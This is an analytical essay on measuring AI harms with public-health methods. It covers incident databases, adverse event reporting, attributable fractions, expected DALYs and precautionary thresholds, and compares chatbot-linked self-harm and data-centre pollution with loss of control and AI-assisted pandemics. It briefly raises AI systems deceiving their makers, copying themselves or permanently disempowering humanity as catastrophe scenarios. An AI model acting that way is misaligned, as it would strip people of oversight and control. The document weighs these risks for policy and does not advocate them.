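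Counts of harm can be unstable, as they are for self-harm. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for relevant American cases, they found two incidents in 2024 and 12 in 2025. Their software estimated that these represented two instances of harm in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. The increase was almost entirely due to two 2025 entries that described large numbers of conversations or chatbots instead of an individual. In a similar database run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, they removed duplicates and general articles and found one case in 2024 and three in 2025, which they counted as four instances of harm.

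Health agencies faced similar problems early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when testing was patchy and reports came in late. They often described which stage an outbreak had reached without waiting for an exact count. Abraham and colleagues propose six phases for AI incidents:

- No evidenced occurrence: nobody has recorded an incident, though some may have happened.
- Rare occurrence: incidents appear now and then, at a low rate for the amount of use.
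- Rapid expansion and unmitigated: incidents grow faster than use, and no effective controls exist.
- Endemic and unmitigated: the rate has settled at a high level.
- Endemic and mitigated: incidents continue, but controls have made them less frequent and less severe.
- Rare and mitigated: incidents are infrequent and mild because the controls work.

A regulator could match its response to the phase, for example by watching a rare harm and investigating one that is expanding. Abraham and colleagues used self-driving cars to test whether the database could identify phases. California requires companies that test these cars to report every collision within ten days and their mileage each year, so its records do not depend on what journalists choose to cover.

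The researchers assigned a phase to each of 85 months, once from the database and once from California's reports. The two agreed in 15.3 per cent of months, when chance alone would have produced agreement in 9.7 per cent. A statistic called Cohen's kappa expresses this on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement:

kappa = (0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

The database and California's records could not have matched in 46 of the months, because the database had no incidents in those months and California recorded at least one collision in every month. They matched in 13 of the other 39 months. The sources also count different things, since California's records include scraped bumpers, which newspapers seldom report. A database of news might do better with serious crashes, but Abraham and colleagues did not test that separately.

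Dividing incidents by miles driven adds information that a raw count lacks. The number of incidents in the database stayed flat between late 2020 and late 2024, while incidents per million miles appeared to fall. Abraham and colleagues take this as a sign that more driving, rather than more dangerous cars, explains the number of incidents. Their evidence for a fall is weak, though, because a trend at least that steep would appear by chance more than a quarter of the time even if the true rate had not changed (p = 0.274).

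The researchers conclude that experts should decide on the phase, using the statistics as one of several inputs. To show how, they read the incident reports themselves and picked out three turning points, including Cruise's withdrawal from California after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in October 2023. This is a sensible way to read the reports, but the researchers already knew the industry's history. A panel that had not seen California's records would provide a fairer test. Experts would also find it harder to judge the phase this way for self-harm, because a conversation with a chatbot leaves no physical evidence for reporters to document.

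News outlets can quickly repeat such judgements. In early 2026 a blog post from the AI Incident Database called deepfake fraud "a default business model", and four days later a headline in *The Guardian* attributed the finding to a study.

### Adverse event reporting

California learned about collisions because it required companies to report them. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues argue in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* that governments should set up adverse event reporting for AI, a system in which companies, professionals and users tell a central body about harm from products already on sale. Their main reason is that developers can't foresee everything a general-purpose system will do once millions of people use it, and regulators know even less.

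Drug regulation shows how such a system can develop. In the 1930s more than 100 Americans died after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine whose maker had not tested its safety. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring evidence of safety before sale, and in 1962 it required drug companies to report adverse reactions. NASA runs a voluntary reporting system for aviation that also collects near misses. People who report get protection from lawsuits and some penalties, which gives pilots a reason to admit mistakes that nobody else noticed.

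Gailmard and colleagues recommend requiring developers to report a list of severe events and letting users and other businesses report lesser harms voluntarily. They would keep the compulsory list short at first because a vague duty to report everything could make the serious cases hard to find. Abraham and colleagues would cover all types of incident, with deadlines from 24 hours for the most severe to 15 days for the mildest. For an agency with few staff, the shorter list looks like the better start.

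Existing laws would miss most of the near-term harms. According to Mengesha and colleagues, California's frontier AI law and the New York law that takes effect in 2027 cover only a handful of developers, and only catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss-of-control events. Neither law would cover a suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot. The European Union's rules are broader, but reports go to different authorities, and nobody is required to combine or publish them.

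Who receives the reports also matters. Gailmard and colleagues propose using existing channels where possible, so reports of failures in AI medical devices would go to the FDA. That could work for some triage software, but it is less clear where a grieving parent should report a general-purpose chatbot that no health agency has approved.

Even a good reporting system would not produce an attributable fraction, because it collects cases without showing how many would have happened anyway. For example, when millions of people get a vaccine, some will fall ill the following week by coincidence, and publicity makes doctors more likely to report these illnesses. American officials therefore treat voluntary reports as a warning and check them against the Vaccine Safety Datalink, which uses health records to compare illness rates. Voluntary reports also miss many events, and there is no reason to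 think they miss the same share every year.

For chatbots, the equivalent check would link companies' usage records to hospital and death records, with strong privacy protections. This may be practical because a few companies hold most of the usage records. Abraham and colleagues found the situation much worse for deepfakes, whose makers are often anonymous and use software that anyone can copy.

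### Attributing a catastrophe

The attributable fraction is a share of cases, and nobody has yet recorded an AI-assisted pandemic or a loss of control on the scale that alignment researchers fear. Without any cases, the fraction is undefined, and reading it as zero would mean treating a lack of data as evidence of safety.

The six phases have a related weakness. Abraham and colleagues warn that a lack of recorded incidents is not evidence that no harm exists, but they also suggest that harms in this phase "may require only passive horizon scanning". That is reasonable for a new type of scam, which the police can investigate once the first victims come forward, but a health agency that waited for the first engineered pandemic before doing more would act too late.

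A researcher could use forecasts in place of observed cases. If AI raised the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic from 1 in 1,000 to 1.5 in 1,000, a third of the new risk would be attributable to AI. Both probabilities would be opinions, however. The fraction would also be a third if both were a thousand times smaller, so funders couldn't tell from it whether the risk is large enough to justify spending.

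When a harm needs more than one cause, the shares attributed to each cause can add up to more than 100 per cent. Phenylketonuria is a standard example in epidemiology. Children with this inherited condition suffer brain damage if they eat a normal diet, because their bodies can't break down phenylalanine, which most protein contains. A strict diet prevents the damage. All of the damage is therefore attributable to both the gene and the diet, so the two shares add up to 200 per cent.

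An AI-assisted pandemic could work in the same way. Imagine ten engineered pandemics that might happen over the coming centuries:

- In six, the attacker needs both advice from an AI system and DNA made to order by a biotechnology company.
- In three, a skilled attacker needs the DNA but not the AI.
- In one, the attacker needs neither, because he has stolen a virus from a laboratory.

Without AI, six of the ten pandemics would not happen, so AI's attributable fraction is 60 per cent. The fraction for made-to-order DNA is 90 per cent. The two add up to 150 per cent because six pandemics count towards both. Both figures are correct, but a table that added a burden for AI to one for biotechnology would count the deaths from those six pandemics twice.

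Keeping AI systems from helping attackers would stop all six shared pandemics. Splitting those six equally, which would give AI 30 per cent and DNA 60 per cent, would mislead anyone planning prevention because it credits AI with only three of them. A funder needs to compare the cost of making AI systems refuse attackers' requests with the cost of making DNA companies check their customers. If screening DNA orders is cheap and reliable, it may be the better way to prevent a pandemic that AI would have helped to cause.

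Suicide also has joint causes. A teenager may die because he was depressed, a chatbot encouraged him and there was a gun in the house, and he might have lived if any one of these had been different. Evidence that he was already depressed therefore doesn't rule out that the chatbot made a difference. If it did, changing the chatbot still may not be the most effective way to save others like him.

The attributable fraction for loss of control is 100 per cent by definition, because loss of control over advanced AI cannot happen without advanced AI. That figure does not show how likely the event is or which safeguards would prevent it.

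Adverse event reports could be more useful here than the fraction. The California and New York laws already cover loss-of-control events, and regulators could learn from small failures, as aviation authorities learn from near misses. Abraham and colleagues hope that responding quickly to less severe incidents would reduce the risk of a catastrophe. But aviation investigators can use real crashes to work out which near misses are dangerous. AI researchers would have to judge without that comparison whether a hundred small failures are a sign of something much worse or just problems that people noticed and fixed.

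## Can expected DALYs rank today's harms against catastrophe?

Loss of control and engineered pandemics have no cases to count. Health economists have long faced a similar problem with severe pandemics, which don't happen in most years, so a burden estimate for a typical year would put their harm at almost nothing. Economists therefore multiply the loss a pandemic would cause by its yearly probability, and compare this average yearly loss with that from malaria or road accidents. The same method can express an AI catastrophe in expected DALYs, by multiplying the DALYs it would cause by the probability that it happens in a stated period.

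### How economists average pandemics

The simplest version fits on one line. pstblog's *Potential Additions to the Global Burden of Disease Study* (2016), written by a blogger with no background in public health, took a 3 per cent yearly chance of a pandemic from the influenza pandemics of 1918, 1957 and 1968. It assumed that each one would kill 62 million people who would otherwise have lived another 49.6 years:

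0.03 × 62 million × 49.6 years = 92 million DALYs a year

Malaria and neglected tropical diseases together caused about as much harm in 2013. But the calculation uses the death toll of a repeat of the 1918 pandemic for every pandemic, and the other two pandemics were far milder.

Fan, Jamison and Summers (2017), in *Pandemic risk*, let the severity vary. They used a curve that insurers rely on to price floods, which shows how likely a loss above any given size is. If r(s) is the yearly probability of a pandemic that kills more than s people in every 10,000, the area under the curve is the average death rate:

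average yearly deaths per 10,000 people = ∫₀^∞ r(s) ds

The milder end of the curve is based on six influenza pandemics since the 1700s, which killed between 0.03 and 0.08 per cent of the world's people. The severe end uses estimates from insurance modellers, who put the yearly chance of a pandemic as severe as 1918's at between 0.5 and 1 per cent. The fitted curve has a fat tail, meaning that extreme events are less rare than one might expect. Among the worst pandemics, doubling the death toll makes a pandemic only about 2.5 times less likely.

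Severe pandemics add 0.93 deaths per 10,000 people to the yearly average, and moderate ones add 0.05. With the world's 2015 population, that comes to an average of about 720,000 deaths a year. Fan and colleagues also put a money value on the deaths, based on what people will pay to reduce their own risk of dying, and estimated the total loss at $500 billion a year, or 0.6 per cent of global income. Earlier studies that counted only lost income had found about $80 billion.

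A later estimate is more than three times as high, at an average of 2.5 million deaths a year from influenza and new coronaviruses. In *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*, Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues simulated 100,000 versions of the next year, varying how a disease spreads, how people travel and how well countries respond. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, published a version of the paper in 2023. In nine out of ten simulated years, no outbreak killed more than about 1,400 people. Only 1.4 per cent of outbreaks killed over 50 million people, but they caused 68 per cent of the deaths.

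Madhav and colleagues report deaths by age group. Multiplying the deaths in each group by the years left at that age on the reference life table gives roughly 100 million DALYs a year, or about 42 per death.

REPPARE's *When models and reality clash* (2024), a critique by a University of Leeds research group, argues that the estimate of 2.5 million is much too high, noting that tuberculosis, the deadliest endemic infection, kills 1.3 million people a year. It also objects that the simulations rely heavily on death rates from before antibiotics and make the victims too young. If each victim lost 16 years, as people who die from air pollution do, the burden would be 40 million DALYs instead of 100 million.

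The comparison with tuberculosis is weak, because a rare disaster can kill more people per year on average than anything that happens in an ordinary year. The point about antibiotics is stronger, because the estimate depends heavily on the 1918 flu pandemic. A disease that killed the same share of people today, 1 to 5 per cent, would kill 80 to 410 million. If that happened once a century, the average would be 0.8 to 4.1 million deaths a year. Modern medicine would presumably lower the toll, but nobody knows by how much.

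### The calculation for AI

Suppose that loss of control over advanced AI killed everyone. About 8.2 billion people are alive, and their median age is about 31. A person of 32 has 54 years left on the reference table, so 50 years each is a slightly cautious average:

8.2 billion people × 50 years = 410 billion DALYs

If the chance of this is 1 in 10,000 a year, the expected burden is 41 million DALYs a year, a little more than cirrhosis of the liver caused in 2013. The probability is illustrative, but it falls between two published forecasts. The superforecasters' 0.38 per cent by 2100 is about 1 in 20,000 a year if spread evenly, and the AI experts' 3 per cent is about 1 in 2,600.

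Nobody has a total for near-term harms, so 100,000 DALYs a year can stand in for one. That is about 14 times the 2023 estimate for pollution from American data centres, or the years lost if 1,400 people died at age 14. The two burdens are equal at the break-even probability:

100,000 ÷ 410 billion ≈ 1 in 4 million a year

If extinction is more likely than that, loss of control has the larger expected burden. If it is less likely, the near-term harms do.

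An AI-assisted pandemic needs more assumptions:

- Size: an engineered pathogen kills a tenth of humanity, or 820 million people, who lose 50 years each. The total is 41 billion DALYs.
- Probability: Shulman and Thornley combine two forecasts from Metaculus, a forecasting website, to get a 7.6 per cent chance that an engineered pathogen reduces the population by at least a tenth by 2100. That is about 1 in 1,000 a year.
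- AI's share: one in ten of these pandemics would not happen without AI. This is a guess, and it lowers the relevant probability to 1 in 10,000 a year.

The expected burden is then 4.1 million DALYs a year. AI would have to account for only about 2.4 per cent of the risk from engineered pandemics to match the 100,000 DALYs of near-term harm. The estimate leaves out smaller attacks, which could add a good deal. In the simulations of natural outbreaks, those with fewer than 100 million deaths caused more than half of the average loss. Madhav and colleagues excluded bioterrorism and laboratory accidents, so their estimate of 2.5 million deaths a year does not include the risk from engineered pandemics.

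| Risk | Expected DALYs a year | Main source of the number |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 41 million | An assumed chance of extinction of 1 in 10,000 a year |
| AI-assisted pandemic | 4.1 million | A forecast of engineered pandemics and a guess at AI's share |
| Self-harm linked to chatbots | 72,000 for every 1,000 deaths at age 14 | The life table; the number of deaths is unknown |
| Air pollution from data centres | 5,000 to 9,000 (United States, 2023, all uses) | Models of pollution and death rates |
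| Biased triage | No estimate | |

The risks at the top of the table have the least evidence behind them.

### How much the probability matters

Expected DALYs can coherently compare today's harms with catastrophe for people alive now. The calculation counts a lost year of life equally whether the cause is a power station or a runaway AI system, and it treats catastrophes the way health economists already treat pandemics. The number of people is well known, and the years each would lose are uncertain by perhaps a fifth. But the ranking depends on the probability of catastrophe, and estimates of that could be wrong by a factor of thousands.

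| Yearly chance of extinction | Expected DALYs a year | How it compares |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 410 million | Above all air pollution worldwide (232 million in 2023) |
| 1 in 10,000 | 41 million | Below all air pollution, but far above AI's near-term harms |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4.1 million | Equal to the AI-assisted pandemic |
| 1 in 1 million | 410,000 | About four times the assumed near-term harms |
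| 1 in 10 million | 41,000 | Less than half of the assumed near-term harms |
| 1 in 100 million | 4,100 | Below pollution from American data centres |

By the superforecasters' estimate, loss of control would account for about 20 million expected DALYs a year, less than a tenth of the burden of air pollution from all sources. Someone who counts only people alive today could therefore accept their forecast and still consider air pollution the bigger problem.

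Ranking loss of control below AI's own near-term harms requires much more confidence that it won't happen. Its probability would have to be below 1 in 4 million a year, or about 1 in 41,000 over a century. A researcher who put the risk of extinction this century at 1 in 1,000 would count as a sceptic in most discussions of AI, but that risk still implies 4.1 million expected DALYs a year. Someone who thinks that users will always be able to switch AI off could consistently put the risk below 1 in 41,000.

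Many funders would prefer to use a range, but the way they average it can matter as much as the range itself. Suppose a funder thinks that annual probabilities of catastrophe of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10 million are equally likely to be right. The ordinary average, which expected value requires, is about 1 in 2,000 and gives 205 million DALYs. The geometric mean, which forecasters sometimes use for estimates that differ by orders of magnitude, is 1 in 100,000 and gives 4.1 million. Replacing the lower estimate with zero would hardly change the ordinary average, so the higher estimate largely determines the ranking.

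The pandemic estimates are much closer together. Fan's and Madhav's differ by a factor of about 3.5, and even REPPARE's criticisms concern diseases that have struck before. Jamison worked on both estimates, so they are not fully independent, but epidemiologists can at least argue about death records from 1918. They can apply the economists' method to loss of control, but not the data, which come from pandemics.

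### Future people and discounting

People who give great weight to future generations would object that 410 billion DALYs leaves out most of what extinction would destroy. In 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research group, released a model that compares health charities with work against extinction in DALYs averted per $1,000. By default it covers the next thousand years. If the population stayed at 8.2 billion, people would live 20 times as many years in that period as those alive today have left. Users can also assume that humanity settles other star systems, but the result then depends mainly on how fast humanity spreads and how long it lasts, and nobody has a good estimate of either.

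However, leaving out future people can only make extinction look smaller. If loss of control already ranks first, including them increases its lead without changing the order. Counting a thousand years of future people would change the order for someone who put the yearly chance of extinction between about 1 in 82 million and 1 in 4 million. Burden studies also have reason to leave future people out, since a DALY is a year of health lost by a person who exists.

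The DALY has a bigger problem with catastrophes that people survive. If an AI system took power permanently but left everyone alive and healthy, the DALY count would be close to zero. The median of 5 per cent in the survey of AI researchers covers both extinction and "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", so multiplying it by 410 billion would overstate the expected DALYs. It would also leave out what many people fear about disempowerment.

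Discounting can enter the calculation in two places. The first is the value of the later years of a lost life. At 3 per cent a year, 50 lost years count as about 26, so extinction would account for roughly 210 billion DALYs. This reduction is proportionally smaller than for a death at 14 but larger than for a death from air pollution, so discounting slightly raises the burden of extinction relative to teenage suicide and lowers it relative to air pollution.

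Discounting can also reduce the value of preventing a far-off disaster. If loss of control could not happen for 50 years, preventing it would count for less than a quarter as much at an annual discount rate of 3 per cent, and about a thirtieth as much at 7 per cent. Shulman and Thornley report that American regulators must analyse policies at both rates. Even a thirtyfold cut is small compared with the range of probability estimates, though it could still matter to someone whose estimate is near the break-even point.

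Discounting affects future generations most. At a 3 per cent discount rate, a population that stayed at 8.2 billion for ever would count as about 270 billion years of life, which is fewer than the undiscounted years that people alive now have left.

Economists discount future benefits partly because people prefer benefits sooner and partly because money can earn a return. The second reason applies to a funder's budget, since the funder could invest it and save more people later, but it applies less clearly to years of life. A year of life in 2076 will be worth as much to the person living it as a year now is to someone alive today.

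### Tiny probabilities and ruin

If every disaster that could kill everyone counts as 410 billion DALYs, a campaigner could invent one, assign it a tiny probability and ask for money. Counting only living people limits this problem, since a chance of 1 in a billion a year gives 410 expected DALYs, about as many as six deaths at age 14. Counting an unlimited number of future people removes that limit. Rethink Priorities found that including the possibility of rapid expansion into space made work to prevent extinction look extremely valuable, almost regardless of how unlikely the expansion was.

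Some of the probabilities in this debate are also close to those of everyday risks that governments regulate, such as car crashes. About 41,000 Americans, or 1 in 8,000, die on the roads each year. A 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of extinction would expose each person to almost the same danger. A funder could sensibly ignore a chance of 1 in a billion and act on one of 1 in 10,000, but it is hard to tell which is closer to the truth for loss of control.

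A yearly average can also hide the difference between a steady loss and a catastrophe. Madhav and colleagues illustrate this with an invented seven-year record of two diseases with similar average yearly deaths. One kills people in a regular pattern, and the other in a single spike of about a year. The contrast is greater for AI. If loss of control has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year, there is a 99 per cent chance that it will kill nobody in the next 80 years. Near-term harms of 100,000 DALYs a year would total 8 million DALYs over the same period.

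Some people will think this gives near-term harms too little weight in the average, because money spent on preventing loss of control will probably turn out to have saved no one. Others will think extinction gets too little weight, because societies can recover from steady losses but not from extinction. Both objections are reasonable, but the average doesn't account for either.

Publishing the chances of disasters of different sizes, as well as the average harm, would help. Madhav and colleagues do this for pandemics. They put the chance of a respiratory pandemic with at least 10 million deaths at 4.2 per cent in one year and 35 per cent in ten. For at least 100 million deaths, the chances are 0.6 and 5.8 per cent. Forecasters could give similar figures for AI disasters, from those that kill 50 people to those that kill everyone. A funder who especially wanted to avoid the largest disasters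 could then give them extra weight and say how much.

### From burden to cost-effectiveness

A large burden shows how much it would be worth paying to remove a risk completely. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) calculates this amount in money. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. If that risk is spread over two decades, it could justify spending 5 per cent of GDP a year. In most versions of Jones's model, spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year is justified even if future generations are given no weight. Jones adds that the right amount depends on how effective the spending is.

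Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry*, show how the next dollar can be better spent on a smaller risk. They compared safety research on artificial general intelligence (AGI) with preparation for a collapse of industry, which could follow if a solar storm, a high-altitude nuclear explosion or a cyberattack destroyed electricity grids. The preparation would cost roughly $30 million to $50 million and include shortwave radios, instructions for farming without machines, and government plans for moving people closer to food and water.

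The researchers agree that AGI is the larger risk. But they assumed that AGI safety would receive $3 billion, while work aimed directly at surviving a loss of industry had received less than $100,000. They also assumed that the benefit of an extra dollar falls in proportion to the total already spent. One of their models draws partly on a poll at a 2018 effective altruism conference, and the other uses estimates by Anders Sandberg, one of the four researchers.

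| Spending on loss of industry, compared with AGI safety | Conference poll model | Sandberg's model |
|---|---|---|
| Next dollar: chance that it does more good | Over 99 per cent | 99 per cent |
| Next dollar: average benefit | 5,000 times as high | 20 times as high |
| Last dollar of the programme: chance that it does more good | 88 per cent | 50 per cent |
| Last dollar of the programme: average benefit | 20 times as high | One twentieth as high |

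In Sandberg's model, the programme's first dollars do more good on average than dollars for AGI safety, but its last dollars do less, although neither risk has changed in size. The last dollar has an even chance of doing more good than a dollar for AGI safety, but its average benefit is only a twentieth as large, because AGI safety has a small chance of being extremely effective. A funder who wants the highest average benefit would then choose AGI safety, while one who cares only about the odds of picking the better option would have no reason to prefer either.

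Denkenberger belongs to an organisation that works on surviving such disasters, so he had a stake in the result. Many of the inputs are guesses about how far a disaster would damage humanity's long-term prospects. However, the result for the next dollar is fairly robust, because AGI safety ranked higher only when the researchers set four inputs in Sandberg's model, or seven in the other, to pessimistic values at the same time.

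They also estimate that AGI safety saves lives in the present generation for $16 to $12,000 each, compared with $900 to $7,000 for the global health programmes that GiveWell assesses. Measuring in DALYs would favour the health programmes somewhat, because many of the people they save are small children with more than 80 years left on the reference table, while the average person saved from extinction has about 50.

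The same reasoning applies to AI's own harms. Suppose $10 million spent on crisis protocols and triage audits would remove 5 per cent of the assumed near-term burden for a year, averting 5,000 DALYs. To avert as many expected DALYs, $10 million of safety research would have to lower the chance of extinction that year by about 1 in 82 million. If that chance is 1 in 10,000, the research would have to remove one part in 8,200 of the risk. If it is 1 in 10 million, the research would have to remove 12 per cent, which is much less plausible. Researchers could check the effect of the crisis protocols against hospital records, but not the effect of the safety research.

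Safety work could increase the danger, for example by helping a company build a powerful system sooner. Rethink Priorities models AI projects as having a nontrivial chance of backfiring. When the model included a long future, the average result kept switching between positive and negative even after 150,000 simulations, and settled only after billions. The group concludes that funders have little ability to predict how much good a single project will do.

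Martin and Pindyck (2015) argue that a society facing several possible catastrophes should not necessarily avert every one for which the benefit exceeds the cost, partly because the costs add up. A country might willingly give up 40 per cent of its income to prevent any one of three disasters, but it can't give up 120 per cent to prevent them all. According to a summary by the American Economic Association, each possible catastrophe also affects which other risks are worth taking, so governments should consider them together. A funder who assessed loss of control and an AI-assisted pandemic separately could therefore rank them correctly and still misjudge how much to spend on each.

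### Present harms that make catastrophe more likely

The calculation so far has treated near-term harm and catastrophe as separate, but Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) argue in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* that they may be connected. They borrow Ord's idea of an existential risk factor, which is something that raises the chance of a disaster that destroys humanity's prospects, or weakens people's ability to respond to one, though it may not cause the disaster itself. War between great powers is the usual example, because it could lead countries to develop and use worse weapons.

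Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen suggest several ways existing AI could have a similar effect. Governments that fear falling behind in AI may neglect safety, cooperate less and invest in autonomous weapons. Technology companies may become too powerful for states to regulate. When Australia proposed making platforms pay for news in 2021, Facebook restricted Australian news outlets and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine. A government that could not make a company fix a companion chatbot would probably also struggle to stop that company from training a dangerous system.

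Even a weak connection between near-term harms and extinction risk could change the ranking. If the yearly chance of extinction is 1 in 10,000 and a near-term harm raises it by 1 per cent, to 1.01 in 10,000, the harm adds 410,000 expected DALYs a year. That is about four times the 100,000 DALYs assumed for all near-term harms. An increase of a quarter of 1 per cent would roughly match that assumed total.

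This would also change the order among near-term harms. Mass surveillance and political manipulation cause few DALYs directly, but they could rank highest if they made governments less able to handle a crisis. Air pollution from data centres would gain little priority, because it has no obvious effect on whether people keep control of AI.

The argument is also weak for people who reject the estimates of extinction risk. If they put the chance at 1 in 10 million a year, the same 1 per cent increase adds only 410 DALYs. The 410,000 DALYs are already part of the expected burden of loss of control, so people who accept that figure would inflate the total by adding it to both rows of a table.

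Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen present their view as a hypothesis and do not estimate the strength of any of the connections. They say little about AI's benefits, although they accept that it could help people respond to existential risks. Some present harms might even lower the chance of catastrophe. For example, a scandal over chatbots could lead governments to regulate AI developers before they build anything more dangerous. A funder would need separate evidence on whether each harm raises the risk of catastrophe, and by how much.

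## What would a precautionary threshold say about AI?

The ranking by expected DALYs depends on a probability of catastrophe that nobody can measure. A government that distrusts the ranking could instead ask which risks are too large to accept. Public health agencies answer that question with precautionary thresholds, which are levels of possible harm, or of evidence, at which someone must act to protect people before anyone has proved the harm. Regulators have set such thresholds for food additives, drinking water and nuclear power stations, and AI companies now set some for their own models.

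### Three meanings of precaution

People use the word "precaution" for rules of very different strength. The weakest rules permit a government to act without proof. The best-known example is the Rio Declaration, adopted by governments at a United Nations conference in 1992. It states that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, "lack of full scientific certainty shall not be used as a reason for postponing" cost-effective measures to protect the environment. A minister could accept this rule and still decline to act because the measure costs too much.

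A stronger rule makes action a duty. In 1998 a group of scientists, lawyers and campaigners met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, and declared that when an activity threatens health or the environment, "precautionary measures should be taken" even if the science is incomplete. Unlike the Rio wording, their statement doesn't require the damage to be serious or the measures to be cost-effective. It also puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out the activity, "rather than the public".

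These rules would treat a companion chatbot differently. Permission to act is enough to justify California's law on crisis protocols, which legislators passed although nobody knew the relative risk of suicide among users. A duty to act would require every government that heard a plausible case to do something similar. If the company had the burden of proof, it would have to show that its chatbot was safe before selling it. But researchers would need to observe about 5,100 suicides to detect a relative risk of 1.1, and the company can't observe users before the product is on sale. A regulator would have to accept weaker evidence, such as how the chatbot replies in tests, and decide how much was enough.

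That decision matters even more for loss of control. The moratorium Federspiel and colleagues wanted and the Future of Life Institute's proposed ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe both put the burden of proof on developers. Nobody can run a trial of a system powerful enough to take control and see whether it does. A regulator that required such a trial would in effect be imposing a permanent ban.

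### Zero tolerance and the WHO limit

The strictest possible threshold is zero. *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*, an essay comparing AI with toxic industrial chemicals, cites the Delaney Clause, which the US Congress passed in 1958. The clause forbade the approval of any food additive that caused cancer in people or animals, whatever the dose. The FDA then moved against artificial sweeteners based on studies in rats. Critics said the rats had eaten unrealistic amounts, and public health advocates answered that better instruments were revealing harms that had always been there.

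Saccharin shows the problem with ignoring the dose. The FDA tried to ban it in 1977, but Congress blocked the ban and required a warning label instead. Congress dropped that requirement in 2000, after scientists had concluded that saccharin caused cancer in rats through a process that does not occur in people.

A zero limit also becomes stricter as detection improves. Chemists learned to find traces of a few parts per billion, so substances that had passed in 1958 could fail a decade later. The same would happen if a government banned every chatbot that had ever contributed to a suicide. A company that searched its records more carefully would be more likely to find a case and lose its product, so companies would have a good reason not to search.

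No developer could ever comply with a zero-tolerance threshold for extinction risk, although zero tolerance looks more attractive for extinction because nobody could correct the mistake. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that people can make the risks of AI very small but never "precisely zero", as with everything in life. He has an obvious interest in arguing this, but aircraft and vaccines can't be made risk-free either.

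A numerical limit avoids this problem by setting how much harm is tolerable. In its drinking water guidelines, WHO aims to keep the burden from a contaminant below one millionth of a DALY per person per year, or about 32 seconds of healthy life. For a chemical that causes cancer, this allows roughly one extra case per 100,000 people who drink the water all their lives. For a germ that causes mild diarrhoea and very rarely kills, it allows about one case a year per 1,000 people. Because the limit is measured in DALYs, it can apply to both a rare fatal disease and a common mild one.

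It can also cover extinction. At the average of 50 years lost per person from the earlier calculation, the limit implies:

highest tolerable yearly probability = 0.000001 ÷ 50 = 1 in 50 million

That is 1 in 500,000 over a century. The illustrative chance of 1 in 10,000 a year is 5,000 times the limit. The superforecasters' estimate, which many alignment researchers think is far too low, is about 2,500 times the limit. Even a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction from AI this century would be 500 times the limit.

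A person who is certain that users can always switch AI off might put the probability of losing control of it below 1 in 50 million, but a regulator would have no way to check that estimate. Even looser limits are hard to verify without good data. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites a limit from American aviation, where the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour, or about 1 in 114,000 over a year of continuous flying. Aircraft engineers can support a claim to meet that limit because they know how often pumps, sensors and engines fail and can combine those rates. AI developers have no comparable record of failures that would lead to loss of control.

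### Can a limit for water apply to AI?

The obvious objection to borrowing the WHO limit for arsenic is that AI could bring large benefits, and some of them may depend on the same abilities that make it dangerous. Arsenic in drinking water does nobody any good, and a water company can remove it and still supply water.

WHO makes allowances when a hazard comes with a benefit. Chlorine kills germs in water but leaves by-products, some of which may cause cancer, and WHO tells suppliers not to weaken disinfection to reduce them. It also accepts that where people face a heavy burden of disease from other sources, a limit 10 or 100 times looser may be more realistic. Loosened 100 times, the limit would allow a yearly chance of extinction of 1 in 500,000, which is still 50 times stricter than a limit of 1 in 10,000.

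Koessler and colleagues think that larger benefits can justify a looser threshold, and DALYs give a rough idea of how much looser. Diseases and injuries account for about 2.5 billion DALYs a year worldwide. If advanced AI prevented 1 per cent of that, it would avert 25 million DALYs a year, equal to the expected loss from a yearly extinction risk of about 1 in 16,000. Society could then accept a risk about 3,000 times the WHO limit before the expected harm exceeded the benefit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) hopes for much more than 1 per cent, since he believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

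This calculation overstates the case for AI. A system that designs drugs may not need the ability to deceive its makers or copy itself, so most of the medical benefit might come from safer systems. In that case, a regulator should count only the extra benefit of the more dangerous system. The calculation also ignores who gains, even though people who could never afford the new drugs would face the same risk of extinction as everyone else.

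Limits in other industries vary too much to settle the matter. Koessler and colleagues found that many regulators limit one person's risk of death to 1 in a million a year. In the British nuclear industry, a risk to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. In industries that set two limits like this, operators must reduce any risk between them until reducing it further would cost far more than it was worth.

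Limits for accidents that kill many people at once differ even more. For an accident with 1,000 deaths, a British authority considering the transport of dangerous substances judged a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 unacceptable. A Swiss authority considering tunnels and fixed installations set the limit at 1 in a billion.

| Rule borrowed | Highest yearly chance of extinction it would allow |
|---|---|
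| British nuclear industry, upper limit on one person's risk | 1 in 10,000 |
| Common limit on one person's risk | 1 in 1 million |
| WHO limit for drinking water | 1 in 50 million |
| British limit for 1,000 deaths, scaled in proportion to the world's population | 1 in 82 billion |

The strictest and loosest of these thresholds differ by a factor of about 8 million, although each is a real rule or a simple extension of one. The nuclear limit is also hard to apply to AI because it covers each plant separately. If every AI model counted as a plant, ten companies could each meet the limit while together exposing the public to ten times the risk.

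A government could reasonably choose a limit between the first two rows, because people already accept such risks from industries that benefit them. But it would have to make that choice itself, since public health practice doesn't establish which limit suits a technology that is both useful and possibly fatal to everyone.

### Thresholds that AI companies use

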